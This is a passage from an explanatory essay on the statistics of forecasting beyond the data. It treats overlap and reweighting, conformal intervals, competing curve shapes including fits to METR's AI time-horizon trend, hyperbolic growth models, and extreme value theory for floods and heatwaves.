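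Reweighting needs overlap, which means that every kind of target case also occurs among the past cases. Now suppose that only 60 of the 100 technologies are in the upper group and that 20 others automate 30 per cent of hours. The record contains no technologies like those 20, so their weight would be 0.2/0, which is undefined. The forecaster could drop them and reweight for the other 80, which gives 50 per cent, but that estimate applies only to familiar technologies.

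The overall rate for all 100 technologies is still between 40 and 60 per cent, because the 80 familiar ones should produce 4 + 36 = 40 falls and the 20 unfamiliar ones could produce anything from 0 to 20. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) uses the same reasoning to estimate the effects of treatments, and its bounds are informative when the group without overlap is small. A forecast about a single technology at 30 per cent of hours is entirely about a case without overlap, so the range is 0 to 100 per cent.

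Very thin overlap is almost as bad. If a record of 1,000 technologies contains one at 30 per cent of hours, and half of the targets are at that level, that precedent gets a weight of 500, which is half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about four.

The problem also grows with the length of the forecast. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, study weights for whole sequences of events, such as the yearly course of employment after a new technology arrives. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If each year's mismatch cuts the effective sample to 80 per cent of its size and the years are independent, the sample falls to 11 per cent after ten years and 1 per cent after twenty. If in even one year the new process can enter a state that the old one never could, no ratio exists for the whole sequence.

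### What no method can guarantee

Two worlds could have the same ten past technologies and the same chance of a lasting fall at every share of hours up to 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, a fall could still be certain in the first world and impossible in the second. A method that uses only past cases would have the same data in both worlds, so it would have to make the same forecast. A forecast of 90 per cent would be 10 points off in the first world and 90 points off in the second, and any forecast would be at least 50 points off in one of them. Even a million more technologies between 1 and 10 per cent of hours would not help distinguish the worlds, because their outcomes would be equally likely in both.

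The same argument applies to prediction intervals. For any finite range a method gives for the change in employment, there is a world with an identical past in which the change falls outside it. Lawal and colleagues conclude that without overlap, no method that sets its intervals from past errors can guarantee their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, state more generally that regions without data provide no information, so any statistical guarantee there needs additional assumptions.

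A forecast for 30 per cent of hours can still be right, but it needs support from something other than the past cases.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the possible assumptions into three families: a formula for the whole relationship, a general property such as smoothness, or a mechanism. General properties are the weakest assumptions, and a forecaster can work out how much each one implies about cases outside the data. To keep the numbers simple, suppose a much longer record has established a 70 per cent chance of a lasting fall at 10 per cent of hours.

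One such property is a limit on slope. If the chance can change by at most L points for each percentage point of hours, then at 30 per cent of hours, 20 points away, it must be within 20 × L points of 70 per cent. With L = 1, the range is 50 to 90 per cent. King and Zeng used slope limits to bound how far two models can disagree, whereas this limit applies to the true chance.

In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) use a slope limit to study pesticides and high blood pressure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to five of the seven classes of pesticide were closely correlated, so a policy that reduced only some of them could create combinations that few or none of the women had experienced. For one change in exposure that the data poorly supported, the slope-limited analysis and a standard one that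 assumed overlap led to different conclusions about whether the change affected the risk of high blood pressure. Koo and colleagues treat the limit, L, as a setting that the analyst should vary, not one to learn from the data.

For the technology at 30 per cent of hours, any L of 3.5 or more allows any value from 0 to 100 per cent. The regression line through the invented record rises by 9.7 points per percentage point of hours, so a forecaster who wants an informative range has to assume that the relationship is much flatter beyond the data than within them.

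Pfister and Bühlmann take the limits from the data instead, assuming that slopes outside the data stay within the range of slopes inside it. This works for many quantities but can't hold for a probability that keeps rising. If the chance always rose by at least 2 points for each extra percentage point of hours inside the data, the assumption would put it at 110 per cent or more at 30 per cent of hours.

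A forecaster may find it easier to defend a monotone relationship, in which automating more hours never lowers the chance of a fall. The chance is then at least 70 per cent at both 30 and 90 per cent of hours. But monotonicity gives no upper limit, so methods that rely on it, such as those in *Monotone Response for Random Objects* (2026), produce ranges and need the highest and lowest possible outcomes to bound them. Forcing a fitted curve to be monotone is a weaker step. *Conformalized Rate-Adaptive Sensing* (2026) proves that it tightens a theoretical limit on extrapolation error, but notes that the actual error does not necessarily shrink in every data set.

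| Assumption | Chance at 12% of hours (%) | At 30% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Slope of at most 9.7 points | 51 to 89 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Slope of at most 1 point | 68 to 72 | 50 to 90 | 0 to 100 |
| Never falls | 70 to 100 | 70 to 100 | 70 to 100 |
| Never falls, slope of at most 1 point | 70 to 72 | 70 to 90 | 70 to 100 |

Assuming much stronger smoothness can give a single answer instead of a range. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, study holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their exact values on a short stretch determine the rest of the curve. They prove that the error can shrink towards zero as data accumulate, even when every target lies outside the data. How far outside the targets can lie depends on how smooth the function is. Their examples include a formula for the weight of an aircraft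 wing and the equations of fluid flow, where engineers and physicists have good reason to expect such smoothness, but nobody has comparable grounds for expecting it of employment.

Small errors also grow quickly with distance from the data. Suppose a fitted curve is within 1 point of the truth everywhere between 1 and 10 per cent of hours. At 30 per cent, it can be wrong by about 5 points if the error is linear, 58 if it is quadratic and 630 if it is cubic. Wei and colleagues found the same general pattern in their physics problems, where the ratio of the error outside the data to the error inside grew as a power of the distance.

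Additive structure helps when predicting outcomes for new combinations of familiar values. If each of two drugs has the same effect whatever the dose of the other, a doctor can predict their combined effect by adding the effects measured in separate trials. The guarantee from Šola and colleagues also allows for some interaction, but it covers only values within the range already observed for each feature, which ends well below 30 per cent of hours.

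Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs*, prove guarantees for features of unprecedented size and test their method on river flows in the Danube. They assume that once the features are large enough, only their proportions to one another affect the outcome. This can be a useful simplification when there are several features. A single positive feature has no proportions to vary, so the assumption then means that the curve has levelled off, and the forecaster doesn't know whether it has done so by 10 per cent of hours.

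### An interval that can be infinite

A forecaster unwilling to make any of these assumptions can use conformal prediction, a method that may give no answer. It builds an interval from a model's past errors. Suppose a model predicts the change in employment, and the forecaster has measured its errors on 99 technologies not used to fit it. If a new technology comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank by size among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past error, so the forecaster extends the interval by that amount on each side of the prediction.

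Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted the method by giving each past error the importance weight of its case. The target also gets a weight, and the calculation treats its unknown error as infinite. The forecaster sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights until the sum reaches 95 per cent of the total.

If the 99 past cases and the target each have a weight of 1, the past cases hold 99 per cent of the total weight and the interval is finite. If the target's weight is 10 instead, the past cases hold only 99/109, or about 91 per cent. The forecaster then reaches the end of the list before reaching 95 per cent, so the interval is infinite. This happens whenever the target's weight exceeds about 5.2.

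An infinite interval means that the method gives no forecast. This can happen because the total includes the target's own weight, so past weights that are tiny compared with it stay tiny after normalization. A similarity average divides by the past weights alone, so their small size cancels out and the average still gives a forecast.

The method also needs at least 19 equally weighted past cases to give a finite 95 per cent interval. With only ten, the past cases hold 10/11 of the total weight, or 91 per cent, so even a technology in the middle of the invented record would get an infinite interval. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a lasting fall, the equivalent of an infinite interval is the answer "either".

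The reweighting can work well where there is overlap. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections. When they drew test cases with a different mix of features from the past cases, the coverage of ordinary 90 per cent intervals dropped to 82.2 per cent. Weighting raised it to 90.8 per cent.

They knew the correct weights in that test because they had created the shift. A forecaster usually has to estimate them, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the guarantee requires knowing the ratio exactly or approximating it well. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell past cases from target cases and convert its probabilities into weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) shows that where past cases are scarce, these weights can grow without limit, so a few cases dominate the calculation.

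*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly higher coverage to compensate. This makes sense when only a small share of the targets are unfamiliar, but a cap can also produce a finite interval where none is justified. In the example above, lowering the target's weight from 10 to 5 with a cap would produce a finite 95 per cent interval, unless the forecaster also raised the coverage level.

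### When the link itself has changed

The link from features to outcome has stayed the same so far, but in conditional shift it changes. Suppose an eleventh technology automates 5 per cent of hours over about five decades, as the fifth did. Workers displaced by the fifth could learn a new trade in a few months, and no lasting fall followed. Most growing occupations now require years of training. The regression line gives a 35 per cent chance of a lasting fall, but the true chance might be 80 per cent.

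No check on the recorded features can detect this, because they would be the same whether or not the link had changed. The target's importance weight is ordinary, so weighted conformal prediction still gives a finite interval, but its guarantee no longer holds. Only outcomes can reveal the change, and for a single technology that evidence comes only when the damage occurs. If five such technologies in a row caused lasting falls, the 35 per cent estimate would look doubtful, since a true rate of 35 per cent would produce that run only about once in 190 times.

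Lawal and colleagues give the example of a cheap air-quality sensor beside a road in an Italian city. They trained models on its readings up to the end of November 2004 and applied them to readings from the following months. On any single feature, at most 1.6 per cent of the later readings were outside the earlier range, but winter weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed the relationship between its signals and the actual carbon monoxide level.

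At 30 per cent of hours, the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift no longer applies. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove that where there were no past cases, any probability of an outcome is consistent with the past data. It therefore makes no sense to use those data to test whether the link "has changed" there. Chen and Xia instead match target cases with nearby past ones and compare their outcomes, which requires outcome data for the target cases too.

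If the record included the time needed to retrain, the eleventh technology would stand out as a case without overlap, which would at least warn the forecaster. But Koo and colleagues point out that in studies of cause and effect, adding background variables can remove sources of bias but also makes overlap less likely.

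## Curves that fit the past equally well and then diverge

Even if the link between automation and employment still holds, a forecaster has to decide what shape it has. A straight line gives an impossible 278 per cent for the technology at 30 per cent of paid hours. The usual repair is logistic regression, which bends the line into an S so that every prediction stays between 0 and 100 per cent. Fitted to the ten technologies in the invented record, it gives

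probability of a fall = 1 / (1 + exp(3.52 − 0.528 × share of hours))

At 30 per cent of hours, the result is above 99.99 per cent. The chance that employment recovers is about 1 in 220,000, which is an extreme estimate to draw from ten cases.

Statisticians compare models like this by their log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded outcomes. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit. The logistic curve gives the ten outcomes a joint probability of 0.74 per cent, so its log-likelihood is −4.90. A step model puts the chance of a fall at 1 in 6 up to 6 per cent of hours and at 3 in 4 above that. Its log-likelihood is almost the same, at −4.95, although it has three adjustable numbers (the two rates and the position of the step) and the logistic curve has two.

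| Model | Adjustable numbers | Log-likelihood | Forecast at 8% of hours (%) | Forecast at 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | −6.73 | 40 | 40 |
| Step | 3 | −4.95 | 75 | 75 |
| Logistic curve | 2 | −4.90 | 67 | above 99.99 |
| Straight line | 2 | none (gives impossible probabilities) | 64 | 278 |

Ten cases can't quite rule out even a constant rate, which would mean that the share of hours makes no difference. Doubling the gap between the log-likelihoods of the constant rate and the logistic curve gives 3.7, and the standard test rejects the simpler model at the 5 per cent level only if that figure exceeds 3.84.

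The slope of the logistic curve is so uncertain that the curve's 95 per cent interval at 30 per cent of hours runs from about 3 per cent to almost 100. A much larger record would narrow the interval and distinguish between the constant rate, the step and the logistic curve. But it could not distinguish the logistic curve from one that follows it up to 10 per cent of hours and then stays level at 85 per cent. King and Zeng's bound allows this kind of disagreement.

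### How long a ceiling stays hidden

Forecasts of growth have the same problem, with time in place of hours automated. An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every period. A logistic growth curve starts out the same way, then slows as it nears a ceiling K:

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the turning point, when y reaches half the ceiling and growth per year starts to shrink. Long before t₀, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential K × exp(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives 1/(1 + exp(r(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − y/K. The S-curve is therefore lower than the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, for example, it is 10 per cent lower.

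If each measurement can be wrong by 10 per cent, a logistic curve's shortfall below an exponential can't be distinguished from measurement error until the measured quantity, y, reaches a tenth of its ceiling, K. The ceiling is then about 3.3 doublings away. For something that doubles every four months, the turning point comes about 13 months later. Many independent measurements would reveal a smaller shortfall, but only to someone who already knew the early growth rate. A forecaster who has to estimate that rate from the same data will usually fit a slightly slower exponential, which absorbs part of the shortfall.

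In the spring of 2020, Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model of infection and confinement to Spain's COVID-19 figures (*The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, 2020). New infections were already slowing, but the researchers could not tell when the peak would come, or even whether the lockdown was strong enough to produce one. Their forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the possible paths diverged very quickly. The same thing happened with artificial data that contained no errors, so better testing would not have solved the problem.

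### METR's trend and its rivals

The growth curve that people most often extrapolate in arguments about AI comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

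In 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the estimated pace rose from 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold. The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing and could no longer grow so fast. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, three years of doubling every seven months would lead to tasks that take about ten weeks of full-time work, while doubling every four months would lead to tasks that take about three years.

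Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes making this choice in January 2026, when the best measured system, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised that to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, was measured at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. The measurement was imprecise, though, because few test tasks were long enough to challenge the new system. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

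In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani published a rival forecast in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to one released in November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit put the turning point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025, which was already past. Their S-curve also had a far smaller mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. They warned that this comparison was unfair, because they had fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves and METR had fitted the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting to the horizons themselves gives far more weight to a 20 per cent error on a two-hour horizon than to the same percentage error on a two-minute horizon.

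The logistic curve with the smallest error on past data was wrong within weeks. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which for this curve is June 2025. If the best horizon then was around two hours, the curve levels off at around four. Opus 4.5 had probably passed that already, and even the lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above it.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for their training in step-by-step reasoning. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last turning point and then levels off. In this model, the long exponential trend comes from successive breakthroughs, each taking over from the last, and METR's forecast depends on more of them coming. Ge and colleagues' fit put the turning points at November 2024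 for the language models and June 2026 for reasoning. The fitted curve stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattened.

That plateau had not appeared by November 2026. In METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also report that progress has become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of the update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially on a task set that now included much longer tasks. This is evidence against the two-part model, but it is weaker than the evidence from Opus 4.6 against the single curve. At its turning point the reasoning curve has one doubling left, and the language models may have had some growth left too, so the model allowed for most of the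 growth that a four-month doubling time would produce by late November. The measurement error is also large. Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, put it at about a factor of two in each direction, and worse for the newest systems. With errors of that size, an S-curve can reach its turning point before anyone can tell it from an exponential.

Growth could also be faster than exponential. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to METR's results and found that they fit the past about equally well. The table gives the average predicted date at which a system would complete half of all tasks of a given length.

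| Shape of growth | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (came out faster than exponential) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The three growing curves differ by ten months on the first threshold and by two and a half years on the second, and the fourth differs from all of them. A commenter on the post guessed that METR's earliest results, back to GPT-2, would favour the exponential and a power law that grows only slightly faster. When Moss refitted the models with the older data, all four still fitted about equally well, although none captured a visible kink in the trend around 2024.

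### What the vertical axis measures

Extrapolating a time horizon also requires a second curve, which relates the time a task takes people to its difficulty for an AI system. METR assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated the shape of this curve from results for 26 systems on 228 tasks. The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's.

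Nguyen and Fithian warn that the near-straight relationship is not guaranteed to continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data they used, though they do not dispute that past growth was exponential. If a year-long task is barely harder than a week-long one, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon from a week to a year. If it is much harder, the horizon could stall while the systems kept improving at the old pace. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that benchmark scores may only rank systems, without measuring how much better one is than another. In that case, nobody could tell from the scores whether progress was speeding up.

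*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the slope could be wrong too, and the published data are not enough to check this. These analyses also do not test whether the line will stay straight.

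The trend may also continue on the benchmark but reveal little about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons at 80 per cent success with figures from inside two AI companies, and found them 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, a ratio of 33 would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam reports that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay was getting longer. METR's own update provides similar evidence. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

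### Growth that reaches infinity

The case for faster-than-exponential growth depends on feedback. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic and concludes that AI had probably already doubled the pace of progress there. If faster progress produces better AI researchers, which speed up progress again, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

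The simplest curve of this kind is a hyperbola, in which growth speeds up so much that the total becomes infinite at a definite date. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before. After three doublings, this curve is only about three and a half months ahead of an exponential that doubles every year. After ten years, the exponential has grown about a thousandfold and the other curve has reached infinity. Early data therefore give very little evidence about which is right. Moss fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date to METR's results, and the estimated date hardly moved from the prior.

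David Roodman found more support for a hyperbola in a much longer record. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 with a model in which the growth rate tends to rise as the economy gets larger, subject to random shocks. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Steady growth of 3 per cent a year, closer to what most economists would assume, would make the world economy 2.3 times as large in 2047 as in 2019. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that steady growth is not the natural state of the world economy, rather than as a literal forecast.

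The two forecasts are based on different parts of the record. Over twelve thousand years growth clearly accelerated, although the early figures are rough reconstructions that depend heavily on guesses about population. Since the 1960s growth has not accelerated at all, contrary to what the hyperbola predicts.

An older hyperbola has already reached its date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, which fitted world population over two thousand years with the formula

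population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) gave a formula that predicted world population very well for thirty years. It gives 5.0 billion for 1990, close to the true figure of about 5.3 billion, but 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion people. The formula assumes that growth speeds up as the population gets larger, but birth rates fell as people became richer and better educated. Roodman's curve for world economic output could fail in the same way, or AI could restore the feedback between size and growth by letting economic output pay for more researchers directly. Which of these happens depends on causes that past output figures don't record.

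### Averages, damping, backtests and the chance that every form is wrong

A forecaster who can't choose among several forms can average them. A common method, based on the Akaike information criterion, subtracts one from each log-likelihood for every adjustable parameter and converts the results into weights. For the invented record, the weights are 56 per cent for the logistic curve, 24 for the constant rate and 20 for the step, and the average forecast at 30 per cent of hours is 80 per cent. Equal weights give 72 per cent. Either average is easier to defend than 99.99 per cent, because it doesn't depend on treating one arbitrary formula as certain.

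But the average depends on which models the forecaster thought of. Adding a fourth curve that follows the logistic one up to 10 per cent of hours and drops to zero beyond 20 per cent lowers the equal-weight average to 54 per cent. This curve fits the record exactly as well as the logistic one, so only an argument about automation can justify leaving it out. For growth curves, the choice of quantity to average also matters. Giving any weight to a hyperbola makes average output infinite after the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Forecasters can avoid this by averaging the probability of a definite event, such as output passing ten times its present level by 2050.

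Damping takes a trend and weakens it a little more in each period. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the standard version in 1985, and it has since done well in competitions on business and economic data. If a quantity is now growing by b per period and each later period brings a fraction φ of the growth before it, the growth still to come adds up to

b × (φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = b × φ / (1 − φ)

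METR's time horizon has recently doubled about three times a year. If that rate is multiplied by a damping factor φ each year, the horizon will double 12 more times in total with φ at 0.8 and 27 more times with φ at 0.9. In the first year the two forecasts differ by only 0.3 of a doubling, or 23 per cent, which is well within measurement error. Damping is a sensible guard against extrapolating a short burst of growth for decades, but it doesn't help find the ceiling, and it rules out acceleration.

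A backtest fits each model to the earlier part of the record and scores its forecasts of the later part. When fitted to the first five technologies, the logistic curve has a log-likelihood of −3.43 on the last five and the constant rate has −5.27, which is useful evidence against the constant rate. The test can't separate the logistic curve from the step model, which scores −3.47, the same as assigning a 50 per cent chance to every outcome. The test also extrapolates only 5 points past the data used for fitting, while the target is 20 points past the end of the record. Testing a longer extrapolation would require a longer record, and a new technology doesn't have one.

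AI forecasting has had few such tests. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration, and recommend that independent bodies compare the influential models with outcomes as they come in. Ge and colleagues asked for the same comparison when they published their S-curves. Their single curve shows how quickly it can distinguish between two forms that diverge early. If curves diverge only after 2030, outcomes can't distinguish between them until then.

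All of these methods work with the forms on the forecaster's list. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) deals with the possibility that none of them is right. The paper concerns very small risks, such as the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth, and it splits the probability of an event X in two:

P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

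The logistic curve puts the chance that employment recovers at 1 in 220,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the curve is the wrong shape, and recovery is as likely as not in that case, the chance of recovery is at least 5 per cent, more than 10,000 times what the curve gives. Nearly all of that 5 per cent comes from the possibility that the curve is the wrong shape, so a more careful estimate of the slope would make no practical difference. An extreme probability from a model is only as reliable as the evidence for the model, which is weak when it consists of ten cases.

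A model's error bars usually leave this term out. Even though the method worked on Wei and colleagues' physics problems, a Gaussian process's estimate of its own uncertainty followed the shape of the extrapolation error but understated its size.

The formula doesn't determine how much probability to reserve for the possibility that every form on the list is wrong, or what to expect in that case. A forecaster who starts from the average of 80 per cent and reserves a fifth of the probability will end up between 64 and 84 per cent, depending on what they expect if every form is wrong. If they reserve half, the range widens to between 40 and 90 per cent.

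## Estimating catastrophes larger than any on record

A forecaster who compares a logistic curve, a step and a constant rate can't be sure that any of them has the right shape. When the question is how often an event will exceed a given size, however, the shape is known from a theorem. The builders of a sea wall, for example, may need to know what level the water reaches once in a thousand years but have only a century of measurements, so they must estimate floods higher than any on record. Dutch engineers used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics built for this purpose, to decide how high and strong to make their dykes (Cirillo and Taleb 2020, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*).

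The theory estimates how often events of a given size occur, not their consequences. With data on enough past technologies, it could estimate how often a technology automates more than 30 per cent of paid hours, but not whether employment would then fall.

### A law for the excess over a threshold

The analyst picks a high threshold u and keeps only the events above it. For most well-known distributions, the amounts by which events exceed the threshold come closer and closer to a single family of curves as the threshold rises. Engelke and colleagues compare this result to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve whatever the quantities are. The family is the generalised Pareto distribution:

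chance that an event exceeds x, if it exceeds u ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess. The shape parameter γ determines how fast the chance of ever larger events falls. If γ is negative, no event can be larger than u − σ/γ. If γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ), so each further step of size σ divides the chance by about 2.7. If γ is positive, the tail is "fat", and for very large events each doubling in size multiplies the chance by about 2^(−1/γ).

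Suppose a river's highest level in a year passes 100 in one year out of ten, and the scale is 20. With a shape of 0.2, the chance that a flood above 100 also passes 200 is (1 + 0.2 × 5)^(−5), or 1 in 32. The river therefore passes 200 once every 320 years on average, an interval hydrologists call the return period.

| Level | Return period with shape −0.2 (years) | With shape 0 | With shape +0.2 |
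|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 31 | 27 | 25 |
| 150 | 320 | 122 | 76 |
| 200 | never happens | 1,480 | 320 |
| 300 | never happens | 220,000 | 2,430 |

At 120, where there are some records for the river, the three shapes give almost the same estimate. At 300, one gives the flood zero probability, and the estimates from the other two differ by a factor of 90. The theorem settles which formula to use, but the analyst still has to estimate a number that matters just as much as the choice of formula.

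Estimating the shape parameter γ takes a lot of data. Its standard error is about (1 + γ)/√k, where k is the number of events above the threshold. If the true shape is zero, 100 such events give a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to +0.2, and this river would take a thousand years to produce them. A lower threshold yields more events, but the law is exact only in the limit of very high thresholds, so it may fit the extra events badly.

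Uncertainty about the shape also raises the estimated risk of the largest events. If the three shapes are equally likely, the average chance of passing 300 is about 1 in 7,200 per year, compared with 1 in 220,000 for the middle shape alone, and 99 per cent of that average comes from the fat tail. A Bayesian analysis averages over every plausible shape in this way, so it usually gives record-breaking events a higher probability than an analysis that uses only the best-fitting value.

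### A storm in Venezuela and a lake in Nicaragua

In December 1999 more than 410 mm of rain fell in a day at Maiquetía airport in Venezuela, almost three times the previous record. The storm devastated the state of Vargas and killed an estimated 30,000 people (Coles and Pericchi, 2003, *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*). The year before, Hurricane Mitch sent about 4 billion cubic metres of water into Nicaragua's Lago de Managua, more than double the previous maximum.

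Hydrologists often fit the Gumbel distribution to the largest value of each year, which assumes a shape parameter of zero. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, attributed much of this habit to tradition. For each disaster they studied, they used only earlier data to calculate how rare it would have looked under different methods.

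| Method | Return period of the Vargas rain (years) | Return period of Mitch's inflow (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, best fit | 17,600,000 | 823,570 |
| Gumbel, Bayesian | 2,170,000 | 343,042 |
| Shape estimated from data, best fit | 4,280 | 916 |
| Shape estimated from data, Bayesian | 660 | 311 |
| The same, with daily rainfall | 260 | |
| The same, with separate seasons | 130 | |

Letting the data determine the shape parameter made by far the largest difference. For the lake, the estimated shape parameter was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.11. An earlier team had noticed that the Gumbel distribution fitted the lake's record poorly, and had deleted the smaller observations until it fitted.

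Coles and Pericchi could go further for Vargas because they had daily rainfall figures. They included every day of heavy rain, not just the wettest day of each year, and used the model to identify two seasons with different rainfall patterns. An event with a return period of 130 years has about a 1 in 3 chance of happening within 50 years. Engineers designing a structure to last 50 years would take that risk seriously, whereas they could ignore an event expected once in 17 million years.

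Coles and Pericchi left the 1999 storm out of the data, but they knew about it, and each of their changes made it look less surprising. A forecaster working in 1998 might have accepted the estimated return period of 4,280 years. The later paper partly addresses this concern by estimating the number of seasons from the data as well, and the return period stayed at 130 years.

The evidence against the Gumbel fits is stronger than the evidence for any replacement. An inflow that comes once in 311 years has a 19 per cent chance of appearing in the lake's 65-year record, while one that comes once in 823,570 years, as the Gumbel fit implies, has a chance of about 1 in 12,700. The researchers studied this lake because a disaster had happened there, but even among 1,000 such lakes, flooding independently, the Gumbel fit implies only about an 8 per cent chance of an inflow that extreme in 65 years.

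Estimates of extreme rainfall in Puerto Rico can be tested against a storm that happened after they were made. US government estimates from 1961, based mainly on the Gumbel distribution, put the heaviest daily rain in a century near the town of Ponce at 12 to 14 inches. In October 1985, more than 22 inches fell in 24 hours and set off a deadly landslide.

Cautious estimates also have drawbacks. With 35 years of data for San Juan, the Gumbel fit gives a once-in-a-century daily rainfall of 232 mm, while the Bayesian analysis with a free shape parameter gives 416 mm. For the once-in-a-thousand-years level, the estimates are 312 and 1,404 mm. Hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues that rain on such a scale might be physically unrealistic, and drains and bridges built for it might cost more than the island could afford. An analyst can cut the curve off at a physical maximum, but Sisson and colleagues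 advise doing so only where the maximum is known.

### A heatwave above the fitted limit

Extreme value distributions fitted to heat records usually have a negative shape parameter, which implies a highest possible temperature. In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada killed more than 500 people and broke earlier records by up to 5°C, with Portland reaching 47°C. *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* (Bercos‐Hickey, O’Brien and Wehner, 2022) fitted extreme value distributions to data from 1950 to 2020, allowing for rising greenhouse gases. At most US weather stations in the region, the heatwave exceeded the fitted upper limit, so the best estimate of its probability was zero.

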